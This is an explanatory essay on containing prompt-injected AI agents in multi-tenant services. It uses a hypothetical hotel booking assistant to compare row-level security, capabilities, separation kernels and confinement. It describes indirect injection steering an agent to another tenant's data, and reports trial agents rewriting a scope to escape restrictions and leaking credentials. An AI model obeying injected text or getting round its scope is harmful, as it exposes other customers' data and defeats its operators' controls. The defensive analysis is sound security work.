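# Structural Separation and Filter-Based Access Control for Containing Compromised AI Agents

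## Two ways to keep tenants' data apart, and what a compromised agent changes

Much business software is now sold as a service. One company runs the application for many paying customers and keeps all their records on systems it controls. Microsoft's *Multitenant SaaS database tenancy patterns*, a guide for developers of such services, calls each paying customer a tenant and the way developers map each tenant's data to storage the tenancy model. Microsoft warns that switching models later can be costly.

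A cross-tenant breach happens when one tenant, or someone acting through it, can read or change another tenant's data. Developers guard against this in two broad ways. Structural separation puts each tenant's data, processes and keys in a separate place, so that no request from one place can address another. Filter-based access control keeps all tenants' records together and adds a condition to each query that removes the rows the caller may not see. Both methods are much older than AI agents, but agents have reopened the question of which to use, because an agent reads text written by outsiders and may act on it while its credentials are still valid.

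### A booking service with three hotels

An imaginary booking service has three hotels as customers, the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar, and each hotel is a tenant. The service holds 20,000 guest records for the Alder, 30,000 for the Birch and 50,000 for the Cedar. It gives hotel staff an assistant that answers questions in plain English, such as which guests arrive tonight.

The assistant is an AI agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, defines an agent as a system that relies on an AI model to interpret its surroundings, make decisions and act, with the help of tools, outside data and memory. A language model alone only produces text. To look up tonight's arrivals, the assistant outputs a tool call, which consists of a function's name and values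 for its arguments, and ordinary software runs the function and returns the result. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server offer tools to an agent, each with a name and a list of arguments. The result then goes into the model's context window, the text from which the model produces its next output, as do any emails, documents and database rows the agent has fetched.

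Each tool call uses a credential. The credential's entitlement is the full set of tenants whose data it may reach, and the scope is the tenant or tenants active in the session, which may be fewer. Suppose that the booking company, to save trouble, runs the assistant under one service account with access to all three hotels' data. When a receptionist at the Alder asks about arrivals, the scope is the Alder, while the entitlement is the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar. Wide entitlements also arise for good reasons. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial hotel-management system in which most accounts had narrow access, but operators of hotel portfolios held credentials for many properties.

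The assistant reads what guests write to hotels. If a guest at the Alder types a sentence that looks like an instruction to the assistant in the special-requests box, the assistant may carry it out. This is called prompt injection. The attacker puts text where a model will read it and words it so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate never had access to the system.

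David C traces the problem to how a language model handles its input. A database engine treats commands and stored values differently, so developers can stop SQL injection, an older attack, by passing user input in a form that the engine never interprets as a command. A model receives the developer's instructions and the guest's note as one stream of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers can train models to prioritize instructions, mark untrusted passages, or scan for attacks. These measures make a successful injection less likely, but David C doubts that any of them will ever prevent injection completely, and advises designers to plan as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

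An agent is compromised when an attacker controls some or all of its choices. Such an agent is an example of what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program whose authority someone else can use.

### From shared tables to separate machines

AWS's *Decision matrix* for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, lists four of the possible ways to keep tenants' data apart: shared tables, a schema for each tenant, a database for each tenant, and a database server for each tenant.

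| Arrangement | What keeps the hotels apart | What the hotels still share |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in the application | A condition that programmers write into each query | Tables, indexes, database login, server, machine |
| Row-level security | A condition that the database adds to each query | Tables, indexes, server, machine, and usually the login |
| Schema per hotel | Table names, plus permissions if each hotel has its own role | Database, server, machine, and often the login |
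| Database per hotel | The choice of database at connection | Server process, its memory, its administrator accounts |
| Server process per hotel | Separate processes and files | Operating system and machine |
| Virtual machine per hotel | The hypervisor, which divides one machine into several | Physical hardware, hypervisor, network |
| Machine or cloud account per hotel | Separate hardware, or separate account permissions | The cloud provider's management systems, the vendor's own administrators |
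| Encryption key per hotel, on top of any of these | Data that is unreadable without that hotel's key | Storage, and any person or service that holds all the keys |

When the application adds the condition to each query, a single omission is enough to leak data. *Safer multi-tenancy with Postgres's row-level security* (andrewlngdn, 2026) describes an ordinary case in which a team wraps its queries in functions that add the condition, somebody later writes a search function without it, and a customer who searches for invoices sees everyone's. According to Baig and colleagues, n tools over m tables create on the order of n × m places where a programmer can forget the condition, and no omission produces an error message. Thirty tools over twenty tables would create as many as 600 such places.

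Row-level security (RLS) is a database feature that adds the condition to every query on a table, whatever the application sends. AWS's *Best practices* requires it for shared tables, since nothing else there separates tenants' rows. RLS is still a filter that relies on the application to tell the database which hotel the session belongs to, and as andrewlngdn points out, the database does not check whether this is correct. If the application sets the session's hotel to the Birch for a receptionist at the Alder, the receptionist gets the Birch's rows.

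A schema is a named group of tables inside one database. Giving each hotel its own schema separates little more than the table names by default, because a login with permission on all three schemas can read all three. Giving each hotel its own database role, with permission only on that hotel's schema, enforces the separation. Separate databases are a stronger step, but they can still share a server, since AWS's *PostgreSQL bridge model* notes that a PostgreSQL database is a logical construct within a server. The hotels share the program that reads and writes their files unless each has its own server process.

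Past that point, the cloud infrastructure has to keep tenants apart. In *Cloud Security Guidance* (2014), CESG, which then advised the UK government on information security, relied on the hypervisor and on network and storage separation to isolate customers who rent virtual machines. It added that the strength of this separation depends on the virtualisation product and the security of the tools that administer it. At the far end of the range, Microsoft has published a sample ticketing service in which every tenant has its own copy of the application and its own database, in the tenant's own cloud subscription if necessary. Microsoft rates this design as the most isolated and typically the most expensive. The vendor still manages each copy for the tenant, so if it uses one administrator account for all of them, whoever controls that account can reach every tenant's copy.

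Customers can encrypt their data anywhere in this range, even on a shared disk. CESG recommended this to customers who wanted to depend less on the provider's storage separation, provided that the keys were kept where an attacker with access to the storage could not get them. It therefore matters who holds the keys. Oracle (2024), in a brief on its own cloud, describes object storage in which each object has its own data key, encrypted with a master key. Oracle manages the master key by default, but customers can supply their own. For the three hotels, separate keys would stop a thief who copied the disk from reading the records, but would not stop an assistant from getting the Birch's records through the booking application if the application decrypts them on request.

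CESG had good confidence in well-assured virtual machines, enough for most routine government data. It was much more doubtful about finished applications that many customers share, where separation usually depends on the application's own code and one compromised component may have access to many customers' data. Buyers who needed more assurance could look for software built on separately assured infrastructure, or run their own private copy. The government has since withdrawn this guidance, and CESG's *Summary of Cloud Security Principles* now carries a notice that the NCSC has superseded it. The NCSC's *Cloud security guidance* replaces it and includes the current cloud security principles. The third principle, as Oracle quotes it, calls for techniques which ensure that "a customer's service can't access or affect the service (or data) of another". The NCSC leaves the ways of achieving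 this open, noting that services on one large platform may each take a different approach.

Both generations of guidance address the threat of a hostile customer on the same service. CESG told users of public clouds to accept that an adversary could lawfully buy a neighbouring service, and the NCSC's principle mentions another customer with malicious code in its own instance. With prompt injection, the attacker need not be a customer and acts through a legitimate account.

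The whole range arguably consists of filters at different depths. A database server checks permissions before it opens a database, a hypervisor checks access to memory, and both programs have bugs. CESG itself conceded that infrastructure services would never be free of vulnerabilities. Structural separation can therefore be broken, but it still makes a practical difference. In a shared table, requests for the Birch's rows and the Alder's rows travel over the same connection to the same place, and only a correct condition separates them. If each hotel has its own server and login, a process with the Alder's login cannot make a valid request for the Birch's rows. To reach them, an attacker needs a stolen credential or a flaw in the server, the hypervisor or the provider's management systems.

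### Storage, credential and interface

The arrangements so far mostly concern where the rows are stored. A boundary can also be structural in the credential, which determines what a key or login gives access to, and in the interface, which determines what a tool call can request. A system may use structural separation in one of these places and filters in another.

Suppose the booking company gives each hotel its own database but lets the assistant connect with a master credential, a single account that opens many tenants' data. The assistant can then open the Birch's database as easily as the Alder's. Now suppose the company instead keeps all the bookings in one table, but at the start of each session the service issues a credential for the Alder alone and filters the rows by the hotel in that credential. A bug in the filter could still reveal the Birch's rows, but nothing a guest writes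 can change which hotel the filter selects.

Baig and colleagues use a reservation lookup tool to illustrate a boundary in the interface. In the usual design, the tool takes a hotel identifier as an argument, and the server checks that the caller may see that hotel. In their design, the tool takes a status, a start date and a limit on the number of results, and the server derives the permitted hotels from the signed credential. Even an attacker who controls everything the model writes can't use the tool to request a particular hotel, because it has no argument for one. However, the hotels' data is still stored together. In the production system that Baig and colleagues measured, an application module adds the condition that limits queries to the permitted hotels, using a database login that can read every row.

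Much disagreement about isolation comes from confusing these places. One engineer calls a system isolated because each customer has a separate database, while another calls the same system exposed because one login opens all the databases. Both are right, because the first is describing the storage and the second is describing the credential.

### How much a compromised agent can reach

An agent's reach is all the data it could obtain with its credentials and tools if it did whatever an attacker wished. For the usual design, in which the caller names a tenant and the server checks the name against the entitlement, Baig and colleagues express it in one line. Write E(p) for the entitlement of a caller p, and Rows(t) for the rows that belong to tenant t. Then

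**Reach(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over every tenant t in E(p)**

In words, the reach is the union of the rows of every tenant in the entitlement. The user's question appears nowhere in the formula.

When the assistant runs under the shared service account, E(p) contains the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar, so its reach is 20,000 + 30,000 + 50,000 = 100,000 guest records. The receptionist's scope covers 20,000 of them, and answering the question about tonight's arrivals may need only forty. If the company replaces the shared account with one credential for each hotel, the reach of the Alder's assistant drops to 20,000. The model, the tools and the guest's note in the special-requests box stay the same.

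The sum works only because each record here belongs to exactly one hotel. In the system that Baig and colleagues studied, a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record that another hotel had created, so someone first has to decide which hotel the record belongs to. The formula also counts only records read, which leaves out the damage an assistant can do if it can send email or cancel bookings. A tool can limit the damage by returning only ten results at a time, which slows the attacker, or by hiding some fields, such as telephone numbers.

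Removing the hotel argument from the tool does not by itself make the union smaller. In the design of Baig and colleagues, the server reads the hotels off the credential, and if the credential covers three hotels, the condition lets through the rows of all three. Their goal is therefore that no sequence of tool calls returns a row from outside the entitlement, which is the same set as in the formula. When a tool has to work on one of several hotels, the agent picks from a list of the hotels open to it, and the server checks the choice. To restrict the assistant to the Alder, the booking company must either issue a credential that opens only the Alder or fix the session's scope somewhere the assistant cannot change it.

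The design with a checked hotel argument worked well enough for ordinary software because of an assumption that developers seldom write down. As Baig and colleagues state it, the assumption is that the program's text determines which tenant a request names for a given caller, and that an attacker who controls neither that text nor the credential cannot influence the choice. A conventional booking screen meets this assumption. Its code always takes the hotel from the receptionist's login and puts it into the request, and it passes the guest's note along as inert data. A dishonest receptionist could alter the request to name the Birch, but the entitlement check would refuse it, provided the receptionist's credential covers only the Alder.

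With an agent, a model generates the hotel name in the tool call, and its output depends on everything in the context window, including the guest's note. A stranger can therefore influence which hotel the call names. The server checks that name against the service account's entitlement, which covers the Birch, so the check passes. Every component has worked as designed, but the Birch's guest list leaks as soon as the assistant shows or sends it to anyone outside that hotel.

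Testing the model does not restore the old assumption. Baig and colleagues point out that a run of successful trials puts a bound on the failure rate but cannot rule out a failure. A thousand independent trials without a wrong hotel would put the failure rate below roughly 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the sort of input the testers tried, and an attacker can try other sorts. Baig and colleagues apply similar reasoning to software that detects injected text. Multiplying its miss rate by the number of requests gives an expected number of leaks above zero. Only requests that carry an attack should be counted, which makes the number smaller, but it may still be too large for a service that reads strangers' messages all day.

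Official advice also increasingly favours limiting what an agent can access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners link an agent's risk directly to its privileges, and give the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's. They recommend limiting agents to low-risk tasks and non-sensitive data for now, which would rule out many hotel assistants. In August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice in favour of sandboxing and tightly controlled access, with formal guidance to follow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. David C passes on a stricter rule, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model handling text from some party should hold only that party's privileges while it does so. Under that rule the assistant would lose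 access to the arrivals list as soon as it opened a guest's note. Few hotels would accept that, but a credential limited to one hotel applies the same idea less strictly.

The evidence on these arrangements includes theory, bug records, breaches, experiments and measurements of running systems, and three questions apply to all of it. Can the agent express the forbidden request? If it can, or if an attacker bypasses the interface, which component must fail for the request to succeed? How many tenants does that failure expose?

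Baig and colleagues identify which component of their system would have to fail for each attack to succeed. An attacker can steer the model to a hotel outside the user's entitlement only if the interface accepts a hotel as an argument. A forged credential works only if the signature check fails. If a programmer forgets a filter condition, data leaks only if the layer that should add it also fails. The number of tenants exposed depends on where that layer sits. In one version they built, the database login can read only filtered views, so code that goes around the filter gets an error. In the version they measured in production, the filter is an application module, and code that reaches the database by another path can read every tenant's rows. If a manager's credential covers two hotels, the Alder and the Birch, a successful injection exposes those two while the module is working. A path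 around the module also exposes the Cedar and every other hotel on the service, even if there are a thousand.

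## The theoretical case for capabilities

Long before AI agents, operating system designers disagreed over how a program should get access to a file. In most systems, the program gives the file's name and the operating system checks a list of permissions. In a capability system, the program presents a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) draws the best-known argument for capabilities from an incident with a compiler.

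### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its customers could run a compiler kept in a system directory called SYSX and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write these to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a privilege called home files license, which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

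SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information. One customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had home files license. The compiler then overwrote Tymshare's billing records with its output.

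The permission check had worked correctly. It tested whether the compiler could write to BILL, and the compiler could. The customer could not, but nothing in the request told the operating system that the customer had chosen the file. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the mismatch in symbols. If R is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, a deputy is confused when it opens a target for a user and

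**(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R**

With the compiler as the agent and BILL as the target, both halves are true.

Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. Refusing file names in other directories would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output there. Refusing anything in SYSX was no better, because the compiler's code was older than that directory name and some people were entitled to put files there. Refusing only BILL would have meant revising the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The engineers did add a system call that let the compiler state whether it was acting on its own authority or the customer's. This protected BILL, since a request on the customer's authority would fail. However, some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some of the permissions had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening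 a file, it contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

He thought the failure occurred because the compiler acted for both Tymshare and the customer and could not keep their permissions apart. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until the engineers granted the licence, which made it wrong without any change to the code. The booking company creates much the same problem when it runs its assistant under a service account for all three hotels. A guest's note can then supply the name of a hotel, as the customer supplied the name of BILL.

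With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for STAT alone, and the customer would have passed it a capability for the debugging file instead of typing the file's name. The compiler would have used the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have had no capability for it to pass. Hardy was not neutral, since he was by then senior architect at Key Logic, which had built a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS. But he reported from experience that capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms that systems built with them were usually smaller.

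### Access lists and capabilities

Textbooks often present permissions as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each resource. For Hardy's compiler it looks like this:

| | STAT | BILL | The customer's own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | none | none | write |
| Compiler, while the customer runs it | write | write | write |

An access list is one column of the table. The system stores it with the resource, and it lists everyone who may use that resource. A capability list is one row, and the subject holds it. Since the rows and columns contain the same entries, many computer scientists concluded that the two methods are equivalent. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this conclusion the Equivalence Myth in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003).

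Part of their answer concerns names. An entry in an access list points from the resource to the subject, so the subject needs another way to refer to the resource, usually a name that anybody can type. A capability points from the subject to the resource, so it can serve as that reference. The table also leaves out how permissions change over time and who counts as a subject. In practice, access-list systems treat a user account as the subject and give every program running under it the same rights. Capability systems can treat each running program as a subject with its own row. The booking company would then have a new, shorter row for each of the assistant's conversations instead of one long row for the service account.

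The compiler's row also does not record that its right to BILL came from Tymshare and its right to the customer's file came from the customer. When a program uses a permission without selecting it, Miller and colleagues call the permission ambient authority. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. Unix file permissions are an example, because a program asks for a file by name and the system grants or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. The assistant's service account also gives it ambient authority, because the account's permissions apply to whichever hotel the tool call names.

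### The argument, step by step

The capability argument has four premises.

1. A requester tricks a deputy by choosing a resource on which the deputy then acts with a right that the requester did not supply.
2. In a capability system, the only way to choose a resource for a deputy is to hand over a capability for it, and the capability carries the right to use the resource.
3. Nobody can forge a capability. A program gets one by creating the resource or by receiving the capability from a holder.
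4. The deputy serves each request with the capabilities that came with it, and keeps its own capabilities for its own purposes.

It follows that a requester cannot trick the deputy into acting on a resource unless the requester already had a right to it.

An operating system or a programming language can enforce the premises about naming and forgery. The last premise depends on how the programmer wrote the deputy, and Miller and colleagues concede that capabilities do not guarantee it. They describe a deputy that carries a ring of keys and tries each one in a door until one fits. It has no ambient authority, since it must present a key, but a stranger who points it at the wrong door will still get in. The programmer has to keep each capability tied to the purpose it arrived for. Capabilities make this much easier, because each one arrives as part of a request. In the compiler, one line of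 code would use the capability for STAT and another would use the customer's, and nothing a customer typed could swap them.

### Confinement, revocation and Boebert's objection

The standard objections to capabilities concern what happens after one is handed over. Karger wrote in 1988 that capability systems were fundamentally unable to solve the confinement problem, and other researchers took this to mean that such systems could not stop programs from passing their rights on. Miller and colleagues reply that in most real capability systems, which they call object-capability systems, a program can send a message only along a capability it already holds. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice needs capabilities for both. An administrator who distrusts Bob can therefore keep Alice from ever getting a capability for him. If no path connects two groups of programs at the start, no series of transfers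 can create one. Miller and colleagues also point out that Karger acknowledged in the same work that KeyKOS achieved confinement.

Boebert had made a more exact case in 1984. He imagined two levels of secrecy, with Alice and a memory segment called Low on the lower level, and Bob and a segment called High on the upper one. Everyone may read at their own level or below and write at their own level or above, so information can only move upwards. Alice may write to Low, and Bob may read it. Boebert argued that Alice can store her capability for writing to Low in Low. Bob can then read that capability and use it to copy secrets from High down to Low, which the rules forbid.

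The argument depends on a program being able to store a capability wherever it can store data. In most capability systems the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the two apart and treats reading data and fetching a capability as different operations. The system can then let Bob read Low's data but not fetch capabilities from it, which closes the leak. Miller and colleagues cite Shapiro and Weber's formal verification that such separate controls are sufficient, but accept Boebert's result for systems that cannot distinguish the two operations. Password capability systems can have this problem because their capabilities are ordinary strings of bits, although some designers have found ways around it.

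Capabilities can be revoked, although critics also said they could not. Redell described a method in 1974. Suppose the Alder wants to let an auditor read its bookings for one month. It can create a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the bookings, and give the auditor a capability for the forwarder. The Alder keeps a second capability that switches the forwarder off. When the Alder uses it after a month, the auditor's capability stops working, as does every copy the auditor has given away.

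In a mailing-list thread titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper cheats a little by answering each objection with an extension to the capability model. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, instead fault the earlier analyses for assuming that a system controls access only by changing who holds which rights. Such an analysis would miss a forwarder, which controls access through what its code does. Working systems have included both forwarders and the separation of capabilities from data, which partly answers Leichter's complaint, but a system gets the protection only if its designers include both.

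That condition matters for agents because Miller and colleagues agree that both objections hold for capabilities that work like ordinary keys, which a holder can copy and give to anyone. Many web credentials work this way. In *Comparing capability systems* (2026), an online discussion with Miller, Alan Karp counts OAuth tokens, which let one program act on a user's behalf in another, as a kind of capability. Miller replies that the model of access control is separate from the material it is built from. An OAuth token can thus grant narrow rights, as a capability should, and still be a string that any holder can copy.

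### Rushby's separation kernel

Structural separation has its own theoretical argument, which John Rushby made in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981). He started from a problem with kernels that enforced one security policy over a whole computer, which was that ordinary services kept needing exemptions. A print spooler, for example, had to read files at every level of secrecy and delete them after printing, which the policy forbade. Designers labelled such programs "trusted" and let them break the rules, but then nobody could say exactly what a proof of the whole system's security should show.

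Rushby suggested starting from separate machines. Each user gets an isolated computer with a dedicated line to a shared file server. Nobody has to verify the users' machines, because no line runs between them. Only the file server has to enforce the policy on who may see what, and it runs a single program. A separation kernel recreates this arrangement on one processor. It gives each component its own part of the machine and connects the parts only through declared channels, so that each component's environment is indistinguishable from a separate machine. The kernel contains no policy on who may see what.

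This allows the kernel to be very small. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, built one for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer that occupied about 5,000 words of memory. Each component had a fixed partition of memory. The designers banned direct memory access, which lets devices bypass memory protection, and had each component manage its own devices.

Rushby also set out what a proof would have to show. With hotels in place of his red and black components, let V_A(s) be everything the Alder's programs can observe when the machine is in state s, and let V_B(s) be the same for the Birch. If an operation for the Alder takes the machine from s to s′, then

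**V_A(s′) = f(V_A(s)) and V_B(s′) = V_B(s)**

where f is the effect that the operation would have on a machine of the Alder's own. The Alder gets the result it would get if it were alone, and the Birch sees no change at all. Four further conditions deal with input and output devices.

These conditions describe complete isolation, but real components need to communicate. Rushby's solution is to remove the permitted channels for the purposes of the proof. If two components communicate through a shared object X, the verifier replaces X with X₁ for one component and X₂ for the other, then tries to prove that the components are isolated. If the proof succeeds, X was the only channel between them.

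A program under a separation kernel is much like one with a short capability list. It cannot address anything outside its partition, so the kernel does not have to check its requests. But if the three hotels have separate machines and share one booking database, the database plays the same role as Rushby's file server, and the hotels still depend on its filter. They can do without the filter only if they share no data. An assistant connected to each hotel's machine undoes the separation just as a master credential does, and a separation kernel would allow it because each connection is a declared channel.

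### Lampson's confinement problem

Capabilities and separation both limit what a program can reach. Butler Lampson considered what a program might do with data it has received legitimately in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). In his example, a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to that person. The program could remember the data and report it later, write it to a file, send it in a message, or encode some of it in the customer's bill. It could also signal by opening and closing files, or by varying its load on the processor while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson used the term covert channels for paths that were not meant for communication, such as the load on the machine.

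Total isolation would prevent all this, but Lampson thought it impractical because it would have to forbid even innocent requests to the operating system, which can leak. He proposed instead that a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or are themselves confined. The customer would decide in advance what the program puts into the bill and the covert channels, and the system would enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. A customer who found this too expensive could settle for a limit on how much a channel carries. At one bit per second, a covert channel would take about 278 days to leak the Birch's 30,000 guest records of 100 bytes each, but only a little over four minutes to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

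The channels the booking company provides on purpose are a more immediate worry. An assistant that runs on its own machine and has a capability only for the Alder can still send the Alder's guest list to a stranger if it has an email tool. Lampson also required that a confined program remember nothing between calls. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations and works for the Alder and then the Birch breaks this rule, however carefully the company issues its credentials.

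### A language model as the deputy

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can repair a deputy like Hardy's compiler, but David C sees no equivalent repair for a model. He advises designers to constrain the model's actions with deterministic safeguards outside it, and adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

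Baig and colleagues give a definition. A deputy is stochastic if it meets three conditions:

- **Delegated authority.** It has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which authority to use.
- **Non-deterministic selection.** Its selection comes from a process with no guarantee of correctness, so the same input can lead to different choices.
- **Channel confusion.** Instructions and data reach it through one channel, so anyone who can put text there competes with the person it works for.

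Baig and colleagues say that channel confusion defeats the classical remedies, including capabilities, because these assume a deputy that can reliably tell instructions from data. The fourth premise of the capability argument does depend on this assumption. The compiler's fixed code tied each capability to its purpose, but an agent's model makes that connection again at every tool call, using a context window that may include a guest's note.

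The premises about naming and forgery do not depend on the deputy's judgement. Whatever it reads, a model cannot use a capability it does not have, provided that the surrounding software enforces this rule. Enforcement was incomplete in the trials by Baig and colleagues, where some agents escaped a restricted interface by rewriting a scope that the set-up let them change.

Limits on an agent's permissions can also be lost when it delegates work to another agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own permission is read-only, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. A capability can prevent this if agents can only narrow its permissions when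 they pass it on. *DelegateGuard* (2026) combines this narrowing with limits on a capability's purpose, who may hold it and where data may go.

Much current software still relies on ambient authority. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. Mellafe Zuvic calls this limit capability gating, although permitted tools are not capabilities in Hardy's sense. In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, while an added check against the operator's list of accounts refused the same call. This is the sort of name check that Hardy gave up on,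 and it works here because the operator can list the legitimate accounts in advance. It would be less useful to a manager of two hotels, whose list would rightly include both.

### One tenant's capability at a time

Suppose a manager runs both the Alder and the Birch, and their assistant has a capability for each. A guest's note at the Alder persuades the assistant to use its capability for the Birch. The formula in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* does not count this as a confused deputy, because the manager is allowed to see the Birch's records. But the assistant did what the guest wanted, and the guest is not allowed to see those records. The formula checks the rights of the logged-in user, while in indirect prompt injection the real requester is whoever wrote the text.

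Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, describes the general difficulty. Capabilities deal with the classical deputy that handles a single call, but a program that takes part in many steps may hold several unrelated authorities and mix them. Gallo's answer is to tie authority to the chain of steps that began with the original request. If Cᵢ is the set of permissions in force at step i, then

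**Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ**

and no later step can use a permission that was missing at the start. A request that began with the Alder alone could not pick up the Birch on the way, even if the program that handled it also held the Birch's capability. To enforce this fully, the system must check every action and trace each one to the request that caused it. The rule does not help the manager, whose request may begin with both hotels in C₀.

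*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) grants permission for each call separately. Software outside the model signs a capability for one action on one resource in one session. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts thirty seconds and covers one call. Suresh and Gao consider this insufficient alone, because an attacker may choose the arguments of a permitted call, such as the payee. AgentCap therefore tracks where sensitive values came from and rejects a payee who appears only in untrusted text. With GPT-5.4, it reduced successful attacks to zero on two public sets of injection tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, in a single run of each. Someone must label the trusted sources correctly for the method to work. If the developers marked the hotel as a sensitive value, AgentCap would also stop a guest's note from introducing the Birch into a conversation about the Alder. But if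 the manager had already mentioned both hotels, the Birch would have trusted support and the call would pass.

It is safer to give the agent one tenant's capability at a time. An agent that holds only the Alder's capability cannot choose another hotel by mistake. If the manager wants to compare occupancy, the service can run a separate session for each hotel, have each session return a number, and compare the numbers with ordinary code.

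Each session needs its own context window as well as its own capability. If the service swaps the Alder's capability for the Birch's halfway through a conversation, the guest's note from the Alder stays in the context and can influence an agent that now has access to the Birch. Starting a new context removes the note, but it also prevents some useful work that needs text from both hotels in one place, such as reading their complaints to find a common cause.

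### Credentials that a model can read

KeyKOS kept capabilities apart from data, so a program could not simply copy one into a message. Agents' credentials, however, are often text. If a credential enters the context window, the model can repeat it in an email, a log or a reply, and anyone who finds it there may be able to use it elsewhere. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this as a separate threat from the confused deputy, because a thief who has the credential no longer needs the agent. Boebert's objection applies in full, because the model can send a credential wherever it can send text.

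Credentials easily get into a model's context. Zhang (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages for agents, or about a tenth of those on one marketplace. Debug logging accounted for 73.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities found, because agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints into the model's context. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested seven models and found that they consistently disclosed credentials to illegitimate destinations, sometimes when the user had not asked the agent to log in anywhere.

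One remedy is to keep credentials out of the text the model processes. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe their company's vault product. The agent names a connector, and trusted software adds the credential to the outgoing request only if the request is going to the address configured for that connector. In a small functional test of the product, with 16 probes, the credential did not appear anywhere they looked, including the agent's files and requests to unrelated sites, and an authorised request to GitHub still worked. They judged that the vault does little about connectors with too many privileges, lowering that risk score only from 20 to 15 on their own 25-point scale. They recommend separate controls on what an agent may do, and mention CaMeL, a design that works out the permitted flow of data from the user's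 request.

A connector's identifier is only a name, so its safety depends on how the vault looks it up. If every session can use every connector, the agent has ambient authority again, and a guest's note can direct it to use the Birch's connector. The vault can prevent this by keeping a separate list for each session, so that the Alder session's list contains only the Alder's connector. The identifier then works much like a Unix file descriptor, a small number that a program uses to refer to a file the operating system has already opened for it. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities. An attacker gains nothing by copying the number, because it has no meaning outside the program that holds it.

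## How row-level security works and where it has failed

Row-level security lets an agent ask for another hotel's records and filters the answer, whereas a capability prevents the agent from making the request. Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong, who worked on the Ingres database at Berkeley, described the idea in 1974 and called it query modification. An administrator stores a condition for each user, and the database adds that condition to the user's query before processing it. They expected this to keep the rest of the system simple, because the database could process the rewritten query without further protection checks.

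PostgreSQL added row-level security in version 9.5, released in January 2016, and its developers have been fixing flaws in the feature ever since. Most of the flaws were in code that handles a query after it has been rewritten. Stonebraker and Wong had expected protection to need no more attention after that step.

### Six bookings and one policy

Suppose the booking service keeps six bookings in one table.

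| Booking | Hotel | Guest | Nightly rate (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | Osei | 120 |
| 2 | Birch | Lindqvist | 310 |
| 3 | Alder | Moreau | 95 |
| 4 | Cedar | Tanaka | 140 |
| 5 | Birch | Haddad | 180 |
| 6 | Cedar | Novak | 260 |

A developer switches on row-level security for the table and writes a policy, which is a condition that the database tests against each row. Here the condition is

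`hotel = current_setting('app.hotel')`

where `app.hotel` is a session setting that the application fills in. When a receptionist at the Alder makes a request, the application sets it to the Alder. The assistant then looks for bookings above £100 a night:

`SELECT id, guest FROM bookings WHERE rate > 100`

PostgreSQL finds the policy on the table and adds its condition, with the same effect as if the application had sent

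`SELECT id, guest FROM bookings WHERE hotel = current_setting('app.hotel') AND rate > 100`

The rewritten query goes to the planner, the part of the database that decides how to fetch the rows. With six rows, the planner would probably choose to read the whole table, but with 100,000 it might use an index on the hotel column to find the Alder's bookings directly. Either way, bookings 1 and 3 satisfy the policy, and only booking 1 costs more than £100, so the assistant gets one row. Without the policy, it would have got five rows, with guests from all three hotels.

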